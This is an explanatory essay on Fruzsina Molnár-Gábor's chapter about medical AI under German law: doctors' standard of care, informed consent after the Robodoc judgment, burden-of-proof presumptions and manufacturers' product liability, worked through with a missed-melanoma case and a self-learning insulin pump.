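# Fruzsina Molnár-Gábor on doctors, patients and liability for AI in healthcare

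## What does the chapter argue, and what law does it start from?

In the book chapter "Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare: Doctors, Patients and Liabilities", the legal scholar Fruzsina Molnár-Gábor asks, mainly under German law, what a doctor who uses artificial intelligence (AI) owes the patient, and who pays if the software is wrong and the patient is harmed. AI here mostly means machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from large numbers of examples, such as photographs of skin already labelled "cancer" or "harmless".

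Molnár-Gábor holds a chair in the Heidelberg law faculty, where she works on data protection and international medical law. According to Heidelberg University's *Team* page, she also leads a research group at the university's BioQuant Centre and belongs to the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. Before she held the chair, she led a group at the Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities and lectured in the law faculty, according to *Public Lecture of Fruzsina Molnár-Gábor*, a notice from Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE) in Budapest. Her publication list, *Schriftenverzeichnis* (2022), also includes a 2019 German conference paper on the role of the doctor in medical AI.

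The chapter fills pages 337 to 360 of Wischmeyer and Rademacher's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Springer, 2020). The electronic edition came out in November 2019, and the chapter describes the law as it stood that year. The preceding chapter, Sarah Jabri's "Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare: Products and Procedures", covers how learning machines reach the market as medical devices. Jabri finds that the state has no systematic information about the products in use because it leaves checks before sale to private companies. Molnár-Gábor deals with a later stage, when a doctor is using a device and it produces a wrong result for a particular patient.

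This account is based on the chapter's abstract, 116 notes and bibliography, which are open on the publisher's page, and on Molnár-Gábor's other writings. Anything beyond those sources is general German law or a reconstruction of her reasoning, and is not attributed to her.

### The argument in outline

1. AI can lead to wrong medical decisions. Some of the causes are limits that all AI systems share. Others arise because medicine has to turn "disease" and "health" into something a machine can work with.
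2. Medical ethics and liability law both assign responsibility by degrees, according to who did what and who could control the risk.
3. Patients are nevertheless mostly left to cope alone with the harm that is specific to AI.
4. The doctor's role in all this remains unclear.
5. Lawyers can clarify it by treating the doctor-patient relationship as an obligation in the broad sense, meaning the whole legal relationship between two parties, with its duties of protection and information as well as the main performance promised.

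The remark about disease and health in step 1 matters for how medical software is trained. Her notes cite the constitution of the World Health Organization, which defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. Developers can't train software on that definition, so they have to substitute something they can measure, and their choice can be badly wrong. *Artificial intelligence as a challenge for the law* (Buchner, 2022) describes a program that many American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It picked white patients too often, although Black patients had the greater medical need. Buchner, then a law professor at Bremen, attributes this to a fairly simple programming error. That seems too lenient, because the developers had used past spending on a patient to measure how ill the patient was, and the program then predicted spending quite well. The error was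 in how they defined illness, where neither a doctor nor a patient would readily notice it.

The argument depends most on step 3. If injured patients could usually recover their losses from somebody, the doctor's unclear role would matter only for the tidiness of legal doctrine. Step 3 is also the most likely to be out of date, because it is a claim about the liability rules of 2019.

### The machines in question

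The medical evidence in her notes includes *Man against machine* (Haenssle, Fink, Schneiderbauer and colleagues, 2018), which was new at the time. The study compared how well a neural network (a program that learns to recognise patterns, here in pictures) and 58 dermatologists could tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 100 magnified photographs. From the photographs alone, the dermatologists caught on average 86.6% of the melanomas and correctly cleared 71.3% of the harmless moles. At the same catch rate, the network cleared 82.5% of the harmless moles. With clinical information and further pictures, the dermatologists improved to 88.9% and 75.7%, but still cleared fewer harmless moles than the network.

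This comparison used photographs, involved no patients, and wrong answers harmed nobody. It was good evidence that software could match specialists at one narrow task, but it provided no evidence about what happens when a doctor and such a program work together. In 2022 Buchner took it as given that algorithms were more reliable than people at diagnostic screening, and in 2026 a program that reads one type of medical image as well as a specialist is an ordinary product.

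Liability depends less on how good the software is than on its role in the treatment. *Medical AI* (2022), a later chapter on international standards that Molnár-Gábor wrote with Johanne Giesecke, distinguishes AI as a decision aid from AI as a decision-maker. A doctor using a decision aid keeps the authority to interpret the result and decide, but has little or none when the AI is the decision-maker. The skin program is a decision aid as long as a dermatologist looks at its result and then decides whether to cut.

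They are wary of their own distinction, because even when a system "decides", people have made individual decisions about its design and use. They doubt that an outcome can ever be attributed to the software's self-learning alone. They also agree with the German Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, that lawmakers should not pursue making AI systems legal persons. German medical law keeps the doctor at the centre and treats AI as equipment to maintain and monitor, much like an anaesthesia machine. Buchner worries that this picture of a deciding doctor and a merely supporting machine will fit less and less as the software improves. A dermatologist who overrules the program once a year is still formally the decision-maker, but that status may mean little.

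Engineers also distinguish between open-loop and closed-loop systems. In an open-loop system, the output does not act back on the system. The skin program, for example, gives its result and stops. A closed-loop system feeds its output back into its input. An automated insulin pump measures the patient's blood sugar, doses insulin, measures the effect and doses again. Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke regard open-loop systems as generally easier to understand and explain, which allows stricter demands on the doctor to check the results. But feedback alone hardly makes a machine difficult to understand, since a household thermostat uses it too. The greater difficulty for a doctor is probably that a closed-loop device acts before anyone can check its output.

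A closed-loop system may be locked or continuously learning, a distinction Molnár-Gábor insists on in the notes to her 2020 chapter. A locked pump responds to the patient's readings, but the rule it follows does not change after sale. A continuously learning pump changes its rule, so after a year of use it may dose differently from the device the manufacturer tested. If it then gives too much insulin, the doctor did not choose the rule that failed, and the manufacturer can say that it never sold a device with that rule.

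### The ethical starting point

Long before AI, doctors and courts dealt with uncertainty about illness inside the relationship between doctor and patient. That is why Molnár-Gábor begins with medical ethics. Her notes rely on Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (she cites the seventh edition, of 2013) is the standard work. They propose four principles:

- respect for autonomy: the patient's own decisions count;
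- non-maleficence: the doctor should not cause harm;
- beneficence: the doctor should act for the patient's good;
- justice: benefits and burdens should fall fairly.

None of the four principles outranks the others in general, so the doctor has to weigh them case by case. Clouser and Gert (1990), in *A critique of principlism*, which Molnár-Gábor's notes also cite, object that the principles lack a common theory. They argue that the principles work as a checklist of things to think about and give a doctor no guidance when two of them conflict.

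With AI, such conflicts between principles can be decided outside the consulting room. A developer can tune a melanoma program to flag more lesions. It will then catch more cancers, which serves beneficence, but also send more healthy people for needless surgery, which goes against non-maleficence. The manufacturer usually makes that trade-off once, for everyone, when it sets the program's threshold, and the doctor using the program may not know where that threshold lies. In her abstract, Molnár-Gábor calls for a "differentiated implementation" of the ethical principles, alongside a graduated model of liability. Cases like this suggest why appealing to the four principles in general terms would not be enough.

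In her notes, she also describes three models of the doctor-patient relationship. In the paternalistic model, which goes back to the Hippocratic tradition, the doctor's duty of care is decisive and the patient's welfare comes before the patient's will. In the informative model, the patient decides, and the doctor supplies the medical facts in a suitable form without bringing in personal convictions. The contractual model treats medicine as a service in which the patient's current will takes priority, even when following it is plainly bad for the patient by medical standards. She adds that in the informative model the doctor already knows the patient's values, while in the contractual model doctor and patient work them out together.

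Western medicine has moved a long way from paternalism towards patient autonomy, and Solaiman and Malik (2024), in *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, describe its present form as consumerist. AI fits poorly with all three models. A doctor who cannot explain a program's result has trouble giving the patient the facts required under the informative model, while passing the result on as an instruction brings back paternalism, with software in place of the experienced physician.

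These models matter to lawyers because ethics and law are closely linked in German medicine. Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke trace this link from the World Medical Association, a federation of 115 national associations, which adopts a declaration. The German Medical Association works the declaration's content into a model professional code. The medical associations of the federal states then base their own codes on this one, and their codes bind every doctor because membership is compulsory. Debate within the profession also shapes what counts as good practice, the standard by which courts judge doctors.

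### The treatment contract and the two routes to damages

The main source of German private law is the Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, BGB). Since the Patient Rights Act came into force on 26 February 2013, the BGB has contained a separate set of rules on the treatment contract, §§ 630a to 630h. Before then, patients had to rely on general contract law and decades of court decisions. The Act codified much of that case law. Patients with statutory health insurance also have a treatment contract, even though their insurance fund pays the bill.

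Lawyers class the treatment contract as a service contract (*Dienstvertrag*, § 611 BGB), not a contract for work (*Werkvertrag*), and the 2013 Act did not change this. A tailor working under a contract for work owes a suit that fits, but a doctor owes competent effort rather than a successful result, and the patient bears the risk that competent effort fails. A wrong diagnosis is therefore not by itself a breach of contract, whether or not the doctor used AI. The patient has to show that the doctor fell short of what the contract required, and what it requires of a doctor who uses AI is a separate question.

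If the doctor did fall short, the patient can claim damages under § 280(1) BGB. The claim requires an existing obligation (the treatment contract), a breach of a duty under it, and damage caused by the breach. The doctor avoids liability by showing that he or she was not responsible for the breach, which ordinarily means having acted neither intentionally nor carelessly. Liability is therefore based on fault, but once the breach is established, the doctor must disprove fault. This helps patients less than it might seem to in medical cases, because proving the breach usually means proving that the treatment was careless.

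The other route is tort, a wrong that gives rise to damages without any contract. Under § 823(1) BGB, anyone who intentionally or negligently and unlawfully injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or a similar right must pay for the resulting damage. Her notes contrast this with French law, where fault that causes damage can be enough. In Germany the claimant must also show an injury to one of the protected interests. A patient who only lost money, for instance on private consultations that a misreading made necessary, therefore has no claim under § 823(1), but may still have one in contract. German courts interpret bodily injury broadly, and treat even a medically correct operation as bodily harm if the patient did not validly consent.

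A patient can sue in both contract and tort over the same error. Suppose a hospital dermatologist relies on a skin-analysis program, ignores obvious signs that contradict it and sends a patient with melanoma home, and the cancer spreads. The patient's contract is with the hospital, which is liable for its employee's fault as if it were its own (§ 278 BGB). The patient can also sue the dermatologist personally in tort for injury to body and health. Courts apply the same standard of care to both claims, and the patient can recover the loss only once. The choice between them used to matter more, because until August 2002 patients could claim for pain and suffering only in tort. Some differences remain. For example, if the patient dies, dependants claim lost maintenance under tort law (§ 844 BGB).

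The company that made the program is not a party to the treatment contract, so the patient can normally bring claims against it only in tort or under the separate statute on defective products.

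## What must a doctor who uses AI do, and what must the patient be told?

Under § 630a BGB, treatment has to meet the generally recognised professional standards at the time, unless doctor and patient agree otherwise. A dermatologist therefore has to treat the patient as a competent dermatologist would. The test is objective, so inexperience doesn't excuse a doctor who falls short of the standard.

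### The specialist standard

The statute does not list these standards, so in a lawsuit the court normally asks a medical expert what competent specialists were doing when the treatment took place. Buchner defines the standard in the usual way, as whatever the profession accepts on the basis of scientific knowledge, practical experience or both. Gehrlein, in *Grundsätze der ärztlichen Berufshaftung*, explains that courts in principle apply the standard at the time of treatment. For example, a doctor who missed a melanoma in 2019 was not careless merely because a program sold in 2026 would have caught it.

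Professional societies also write treatment guidelines. In Germany the most demanding grade, S3, requires a systematic review of the research and a formal consensus process among experts. An S3 guideline is strong evidence of the standard of care, but courts do not automatically equate the two, because a guideline can be out of date or fail to fit the patient. When guidelines were introduced, many doctors complained of "cookbook medicine", and Buchner hears the same complaint today about "machine medicine". He gives it little legal weight. Doctors may not ignore an S3 guideline just because they trust their own experience more, and he thinks the same will apply to a superior algorithm.

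But somebody has to decide when an algorithm has reached that status. Buchner would leave this to the law on medical devices, since an individual doctor cannot assess a complex program. A case decided on 18 May 2021, which Katzenmeier (2022) describes in *Haftung bei Neulandmethode*, shows why this is difficult. It concerned an artificial spinal disc made entirely of plastic. The manufacturer had tested the disc on 29 patients and observed them for only three months, yet it obtained the CE mark that a device needs for sale in the EU. Surgeons implanted the disc in more than 11,000 people, and in several of them it disintegrated.

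The Federal Court of Justice (*Bundesgerichtshof*, BGH), Germany's highest civil court, held that the disc was still a new method despite its CE mark. According to Katzenmeier, the mark only shows that the product may be sold. A method becomes standard when doctors have tried it on enough patients, it is widespread and largely undisputed, and it carries less risk or strain and promises better results. A certified AI program can easily fail to meet these conditions.

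Doctors may still use methods that are not yet standard, since medicine could not progress otherwise. Under the BGH's *VI ZR 323/04* (2006), the judgment on a surgical robot that Molnár-Gábor cites in her notes, the doctor must compare the new method's expected benefits and its foreseeable and suspected drawbacks with standard treatment. The doctor may use the new method only if this comparison justifies it for the good of the particular patient.

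### Following, overriding or not using the AI

Suppose a skin program rates a melanoma as harmless, and the dermatologist sends the patient home. Buchner argues that doctors may rely on certification as long as they use the program for its intended purpose, and need not investigate its general safety. But if the result contradicts their clinical experience and gives them reasonable doubts, they must not use it. A mole that has recently grown and bled should raise such doubts.

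German courts are also fairly lenient with a doctor who misreads a finding if the interpretation was defensible, but much stricter with one who skips an examination that the standard of care requires. The dermatologist's greatest danger is therefore probably skipping the biopsy because the program's result was reassuring.

English law leads to similar results. Doctors there are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, provided that opinion has a logical basis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that following a tool is normally reasonable if an official body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends it. Following it is harder to justify if the doctor uses it outside its intended scope, or if nobody has validated it for patients like the one being treated.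 Where a mistake could be grave and the doctor cannot discern a reason for the tool's result, the doctor may have to run conventional tests. If those tests confirm the result, the doctor may rely on it even without knowing how the program reached it.

Suppose the program correctly flags a melanoma, but the dermatologist disagrees and does nothing. Berz denies that doctors must defer to a program merely because it is more accurate. Its average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is right about an individual patient, and clinicians can seldom tell whether the training data resemble the people they treat. She also argues that a program that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform this particular doctor.

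That last argument is weaker than it looks because, as Berz herself explains, negligence law measures doctors against an objective standard. A below-average dermatologist therefore cannot appeal to personal ability. The argument helps only dermatologists who are better than the program, and they would have to show that they are.

The evidence better supports her case against automatic deference. She reports a Max Planck study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on about 2,100 realistic written cases, in which groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of the doctors. Groups that combined people and AI did better than groups of either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. Doctors therefore have reason to consult AI and take it seriously, but replacing their judgment with the AI's would lose the benefit of combining the two.

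Berz accepts that a doctor can have a duty to follow AI, but only if its use is lawful and suits the patient, a body such as NICE has endorsed the tool, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why the tool gave its result. Even then, the doctor may depart from the result for a good reason.

A German court could probably decide the melanoma case without a general theory of when doctors should defer to AI. A warning from a reliable program is evidence, and a biopsy is minor compared with an untreated melanoma. A dermatologist who dismissed the warning without looking again would have trouble defending that decision, but one who examined the mole carefully and had a sound medical reason to disagree might not be liable.

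In the third case, the hospital owns the program and the dermatologist never opens it. In Germany, this is not a breach as long as working without the program remains accepted practice, but it may become one once the program meets the criteria for a standard method. For England, Berz would expect doctors to use an endorsed and sufficiently transparent tool or explain why they did not. Good explanations include that the patient refused or was unlike those for whom the developer designed the tool, but a vague unease is not enough. She also points to practical obstacles. Guidance for the National Health Service lists 29 compliance steps for introducing AI and treats 20 of them as legally necessary.

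### How closely must the doctor check?

In 2022, Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke examined these duties further at each stage of treatment, from the first conversation to aftercare. They found gaps at almost every stage. For example, it was unclear whether doctors had to independently review readings that a patient brought in from a wearable device, or only check that they were plausible.

For diagnosis, they propose a sliding scale for doctors, from checking whether the AI's result is plausible to reviewing it intensively. How closely the doctor should check depends on the type of system and how much the AI influences the decision. They also warn that doctors who know how well a system performs may check it less rigorously, perhaps without noticing. The scale is sensible, but it gives a dermatologist little guidance in a particular case. A plausibility check could mean comparing the program's result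 with the mole and the patient's history, and an intensive review could mean asking a second specialist or doing a biopsy.

They also want the doctor to be able to explain which training data and patient data influenced a diagnosis, and why the system excluded others. This is a demanding requirement, because with many neural networks even the developer could not give such an explanation. It is more realistic to expect a doctor to know which patients the manufacturer tested the program on and where it performs badly.

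More surprisingly, Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke suggest sometimes allowing AI to decide, partly to relieve overstretched health services. International bodies such as UNESCO had rejected this. The conditions would be narrow and would depend on the application and on the type and stage of the disease.

One such device already existed. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the sale of IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, says it gives one of two instructions, either to see an eye specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the image. The task is narrow, and a false alarm leads only to a specialist appointment, but a missed case may go untreated for a year.

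In Europe, data protection law also limits decisions made by AI alone. Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as leaving at least the final decision to a human. Buchner reads it more permissively and thinks a fully automated decision can be lawful if the person can challenge it or, in particularly sensitive cases, has agreed to it beforehand. His reading is closer to the text, which lists explicit consent among the exceptions.

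### Looking after the device and keeping the record

Buchner explains that because German law treats medical AI as equipment, the doctor must ensure regular maintenance and updates, train in using the device, follow the manual and monitor whether it works properly. For instance, a doctor should not use a program on children if it was tested only on adults. According to Molnár-Gábor's notes, one way to reduce the doctor's risk is a contract under which the manufacturer takes over maintenance and repair.

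Doctors also have to act on warnings. In the spinal disc case, Katzenmeier sees a treatment error if the surgeon implanted the disc after receiving the manufacturer's warning. Doctors who use insufficiently tested devices also have a limited duty to watch for reports of problems themselves. For AI, those reports would include notices that an update has made a program less reliable.

Several of the device laws in the chapter's notes are out of date:

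| Law cited in the chapter | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| German Medical Devices Act (*Medizinproduktegesetz*) of 1994 | The EU Medical Device Regulation and a German implementing act replaced it for most devices on 26 May 2021 |
| Medical Device Operator Ordinance, version of 2002 | A new ordinance replaced it in February 2025 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) | In force when the chapter appeared, but generally applicable only since 26 May 2021 |

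The basic duties to maintain devices and use them as intended have survived these changes.

Under § 630f BGB, the doctor must document the patient's care, including examinations, findings, treatments and consent, and keep the record for ten years after treatment ends. The section does not mention AI, but Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke suggest that the record could cover how far the AI had been trained, the data used, how the doctor applied the AI and what influence it had. A doctor will rarely know much about the training data, but can note the program's name and version, its result, and why he or she followed or rejected that result.

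Berz thinks keeping records is essential. She argues that English courts may draw conclusions against a doctor or hospital that failed to preserve information it had a duty to keep. A note written at the time also helps a careful doctor show, years later, that overriding the program was a considered decision.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Medical AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and must be assessed by an outside body before sale. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it.

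Article 26 is aimed at "deployers", the organisations and professionals who use the system, such as a hospital or a doctor in private practice. They must:

- use the system according to its instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor how it works, and suspend its use and inform the manufacturer if it appears dangerous;
- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

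Six months is a short time to keep a log in medicine. If a program misses a patient's melanoma, the patient may find out two years later, when the treatment record still exists but the program's log may not. A cautious hospital would keep both for ten years.

These duties do not yet bind users of AI medical devices. Berz says most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026, but Article 113, as passed in 2024, sets 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

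### Why treatment needs consent

A doctor can meet all these standards and still be liable, because treatment without valid consent counts as bodily harm. The rule goes back to 1894, when the Imperial Court held that a medically correct amputation of a child's foot against the father's wishes could be a crime. In her notes, Molnár-Gábor bases the need for consent on the constitutional right of personality, under which patients decide what happens to their bodies, even if they decide unwisely.

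Consent is valid only if the doctor has properly informed the patient. Under § 630e BGB, the patient must learn what the treatment involves, its risks and prospects, and how necessary and urgent it is. The explanation must be oral, understandable and early enough for the patient to think it over. The doctor need not describe every risk with medical precision. The BGH confirmed in *VI ZR 188/23* (2024) that a broad picture is enough, as long as it gives the patient a general idea of how serious the dangers are and does not play them down.

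Choosing the method is primarily the doctor's task. But if several equally suitable treatments differ in their risks, burdens or chances of success, the patient has a real choice and the doctor must explain the options.

### The Robodoc judgment

The BGH applied these rules to robot-assisted surgery in its judgment of 13 June 2006. In September 1995, surgeons had given a woman an artificial hip using Robodoc, a computer-assisted system for milling the bone. The operation took five and a half hours. The implant fitted exactly, but the operation damaged a nerve, and afterwards she had trouble using her leg and foot. She sued, and the lower courts dismissed her claim.

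The judges found no treatment error. A comparison of the two methods had justified using the robot, the surgeons were specially trained, and neither the nerve damage nor the length of the operation proved carelessness.

The BGH did find fault with what the clinic had told the woman. Doctors in the United States had first tried Robodoc on patients in 1992, and this clinic had used it only since 1994. The clinic had explained the manual alternative and told her that the robotic method was new. The court said it should also have told her expressly that the method might carry unknown risks. Such a warning would only confuse and worry patients considering a standard treatment, but patients offered a new one need it to choose between familiar risks and the promised advantages of something less well understood.

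The woman also argued that the clinic should have warned her that a longer operation made nerve damage more likely. According to the court, doctors must pass on serious warnings from medical science, and the requirements may be stricter for new methods, but doctors need not report mere conjecture. The study showing more nerve damage with Robodoc appeared only in 2003.

The patient still lost her case because she had accepted the risk of nerve damage, which was the harm she suffered. The clinic had warned her about it, though in connection with the conventional operation. Under the court's settled case law, the clinic's failure to mention other, unknown risks did not matter because those risks never materialised.

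Buchner (2006), in *Der Einsatz neuer medizinischer Behandlungsmethoden*, criticised the duty to mention unknown risks. According to Katzenmeier, the objection was that such a vague warning does not help an overwhelmed patient decide sensibly. Katzenmeier defends the court, arguing that a general but unmistakable notice still lets a patient choose the older method. The 2021 judgment on the spinal disc confirmed the duty and stated that the doctor must also tell the patient that the method is not, or not yet, standard.

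A clinic that offers a new AI device that acts on the body, such as an insulin pump that keeps learning, should explain the conventional alternative, say that the device is not yet standard and warn of unknown risks. Suppose the clinic warns that the pump could cause dangerously low blood sugar but doesn't mention unknown risks. If the pump then causes low blood sugar, the patient will probably lose a claim based on the missing warning, as the woman in the Robodoc case did.

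The judgment applies less well to a program that checks for skin cancer. If the program misses a melanoma, the patient is harmed by not having an operation, so the main complaint will be careless diagnosis. Consent matters more if the program raises a false alarm and the patient agrees to unnecessary surgery. A patient might well want to know that the recommendation came mainly from a new, little-tested program.

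A doctor can also argue that the patient would have agreed to the treatment anyway. In the spinal disc case, the lower courts accepted this because the patient had said that he trusted his surgeon and would have followed the advice. Katzenmeier explains that the Federal Court of Justice rejected this reasoning. A court must first tell patients what they should have been told before treatment, and only then ask whether it would have made them hesitate.

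### Does the patient have to know that AI was used?

In 2019, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner called for patients to be told when they interact with AI during treatment. Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke doubt that this implies a general duty to tell patients in every case where AI plays even a tiny part. They also found no adequate guidance on how much a doctor must explain about how a particular system works.

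Cohen reached a similar view of American law in 2020. He imagines a doctor who recommends removing a patient's prostate without mentioning that an AI system suggested it. Some US states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose, and others what a reasonable patient would find important. Cohen thinks staying silent about the AI is generally lawful under both tests. Doctors also draw on lectures, journal articles and memories of earlier patients, and nobody expects them to list these.

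Cohen tests this against less favourable comparisons. Patients would certainly want to know if their doctor had consulted an astrologer, and an opaque program might seem similar. Cohen answers that doctors also prescribe aspirin without explaining how it works, because they have good reason to believe it works. He is more troubled by the comparison with a substitute surgeon. A patient who agrees to one surgeon has not agreed to another, and a program whose recommendations the doctor adopts automatically is close to being a substitute.

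He therefore thinks a duty to disclose is more plausible if the AI is opaque or dominates the decision, if the hospital uses it to save money, or if the patient asks. He is unsure that courts would go even that far. He also considers requiring disclosure when nobody has independently reviewed the program, but wonders why lawmakers would not simply require the review. Legislatures have since begun to change the law. Since September 2025, Texas Senate Bill 1188 has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis.

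Berz goes further than Cohen and thinks patients in England are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful role in their diagnosis or treatment, especially if it largely replaces the doctor's judgment. If a program is known to work less well for a group the patient belongs to, the doctor may have to disclose that as a risk. She is more hesitant if nobody has tested the program on that group, because abstract uncertainty does not trigger the duty to disclose. German law is probably stricter on this point, at least for new methods, since the Robodoc judgment requires doctors to mention that kind of uncertainty.

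## Who pays when the AI is wrong, the doctor or the manufacturer?

A patient who sues the doctor must normally convince the judge that the doctor breached a duty, that the patient suffered an injury, and that the breach caused it (§ 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure). A patient who shows only that carelessness was the more likely cause can still lose, although absolute certainty is not required. The judge has more freedom to estimate the resulting losses, such as lost future earnings (§ 287).

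Causation is often the hardest thing to prove when a doctor misses a cancer. A patient with melanoma has to show that the dermatologist should have done a biopsy, and that an operation at that time would have stopped the cancer from spreading. The dermatologist can reply that it had probably spread already.

### When the court presumes an error

§ 630h BGB helps patients with some of this proof:

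- If a risk that the doctor or hospital could fully control harms the patient, the court presumes a treatment error.
- If the record omits an important measure that was medically necessary, the court presumes that the doctor did not take it.
- If the doctor lacked the skills for the treatment, the court presumes that this caused the injury.
- If the doctor made a gross error that could have caused the injury, the court presumes that it did.

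A gross error clearly violates established medical rules and is incomprehensible from a professional point of view. The presumption of causation can also apply after a lesser error, if the doctor failed to do a necessary test. The patient must then show that the test would probably have revealed something serious, and that failing to act on it would have been a gross error. The missed melanoma fits this rule well. If the mole looked suspicious, a biopsy would probably have shown cancer, and no dermatologist could justify leaving the cancer untreated. The dermatologist would then have to prove that earlier surgery would not have helped.

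Molnár-Gábor's notes cite the BGH's judgment VI ZR 158/06 of 20 March 2007 on fully controllable risks. A patient had developed an abscess after injections at a medical practice, and the bacteria came from one of its assistants. Because the infection came from an area under the practice's control, the practice had to prove it had taken the necessary precautions, and it could not. The patient did not have to prove which hygiene rule the staff had broken.

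Courts apply the same idea to equipment, for example when an anaesthesia machine fails during an operation. Since German medical law treats AI as equipment, a patient's lawyer could argue that a wrong result from an AI system is also a fully controllable risk. That argument works for some failures, because a hospital can make sure that staff install updates, choose the right settings and do not mix up two patients' photographs.

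It works less well if an intact, properly maintained program misreads a mole. Cahill, Duffourc and Gerke point out in *The AI-enhanced surgeon* that users usually can't see how an AI model reaches its results, but this opacity probably doesn't decide the legal question. Staff in a medical practice can't see bacteria either, yet they can control them by disinfecting. A hospital has no comparable routine for preventing wrong classifications.

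It is harder to decide whether the hospital controls the risk when a system keeps learning. If the hospital can switch the learning off or set a maximum dose, it has some control, and a court could reasonably presume an error if it did neither. If only the manufacturer can do these things, the hospital does not control the risk. Being able to refuse the device is not enough to count as control, because a hospital can also refuse to operate on anyone, and every risk of surgery would then be fully controllable.

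### What the manufacturer owed in 2020

The manufacturer's fault-based liability, called producer's liability, comes from § 823(1) BGB. Courts have developed four duties:

- to design the product safely;
- to manufacture each item according to the design;
- to give adequate instructions and warnings;
- to monitor the product after sale and react to dangers.

The design duty matters most for software because every copy is normally identical, so a serious mistake is in all of them. The monitoring duty matters for learning systems because it continues after sale. A manufacturer that hears of dangerous doses must at least warn users.

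Patients do not always have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, traces this field to the BGH's fowl-pest judgment of 1968. A vet had vaccinated a farmer's chickens with a contaminated vaccine, and thousands of them died. Since then, if a claimant proves that a product was defective when it left the manufacturer, the manufacturer has generally had to disprove fault.

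Under the Product Liability Act of 1989, the patient had to prove a defect, an injury and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. A product was defective if it lacked the safety that people could reasonably expect when the manufacturer put it on the market. The Act defined products as movable things and electricity. This clearly covered a pump with software inside, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered programs that users downloaded or opened in a browser.

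Two defences were especially important for AI. Under § 1(2) no. 2, the manufacturer was not liable if, in the circumstances, the product probably did not have the defect when it went on the market. Under § 1(2) no. 5, the development-risk defence, the manufacturer was not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of that time.

Wagner (2026), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the German parliament (the Bundestag), reports no known case in 40 years in which a manufacturer succeeded with the development-risk defence. The BGH does not allow the defence for manufacturing defects. In a 2009 case about airbags, the court asked whether the general danger of the chosen design was discoverable, not whether anyone could have foreseen the particular fault. A manufacturer that sells a learning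 pump knows that the pump may learn something harmful, even if the manufacturer cannot predict what.

A maintenance contract with the manufacturer, which Molnár-Gábor mentions in the notes, does not by itself protect the doctor from the patient's claim. If the manufacturer carries out maintenance that the hospital owes the patient, the hospital is liable for the manufacturer's carelessness under § 278 BGB. The hospital can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The contract is still useful because it gives the work to the company that understands the software. It also gives the manufacturer regular access to the device, which makes it harder for the manufacturer to claim that it didn't know about a problem.

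### A locked program that misses a melanoma

Suppose a dermatologist photographs a mole, the locked program classifies it as benign, and the dermatologist sends the patient home, but the mole is a melanoma. If the mole had grown and bled, the patient has a good claim against the dermatologist, who should have done a biopsy regardless of the program's result. The presumption about omitted tests may also relieve the patient of having to prove causation.

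But suppose the mole would have looked harmless to any competent dermatologist. The dermatologist used a certified program correctly and had no reason to doubt it, so there was no breach. The presumption for fully controllable risks probably does not help the patient, because the program was working as the manufacturer intended.

The patient can seek compensation from the manufacturer. A locked program does not change after it is sold, so the company cannot argue that the defect arose later. But a defect is hard to prove, because a program can perform exactly as promised and still miss this patient's cancer. Even the network that outperformed the dermatologists in the 2018 study missed about 13% of the melanomas. The patient would need further evidence, for example that the program did much worse on dark skin and the manufacturer failed to warn doctors. In 2020, the manufacturer held most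 of that evidence in its files.

### An insulin pump that changes its dosing

Suppose a patient uses an insulin pump at home. The pump was safe when sold, but it keeps learning. After a year, it gives too much insulin one night, and the patient suffers brain damage from low blood sugar.

The doctor who prescribed the pump is liable if he or she chose an unsuitable device, ignored alarming readings or skipped necessary check-ups. Otherwise the doctor probably breached no duty, because he or she could hardly have fully controlled a device that changed its own rule while the patient was using it at home.

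The patient has two main arguments against the manufacturer in tort. The pump should have had a maximum dose that its software could not learn to override, and the manufacturer should have reacted if similar cases had already occurred. Under the Product Liability Act, the manufacturer would reply that the harmful dosing rule did not exist when it sold the pump. The patient's best answer is that the defect was the pump's ability to learn such a rule, which it had from the start. This is a strong argument, but the patient needs an expert to explain how the software learned and what safer design was available.

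Failures in other patients' devices may be less useful than usual as evidence of a defect. In 2015, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that when a group of pacemakers or implantable defibrillators has an abnormally high risk of failure, a court can treat every device in the group as defective, without proof that the particular device had the fault. But pumps that learn from their own users may each end up with a different rule, so one pump's failure may be weak evidence that another is defective. The comparison is still useful if the pumps all share the same unsafe learning method.

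### Does the patient really bear the loss?

The examples support Molnár-Gábor's conclusion that patients mostly bear AI-specific harm themselves. The doctor is responsible for using the AI carefully, the hospital for organisation and maintenance, and the manufacturer for the product. Each pays only if the patient proves the requirements for a claim against them. If the doctor was careful and the patient cannot prove a defect, nobody pays.

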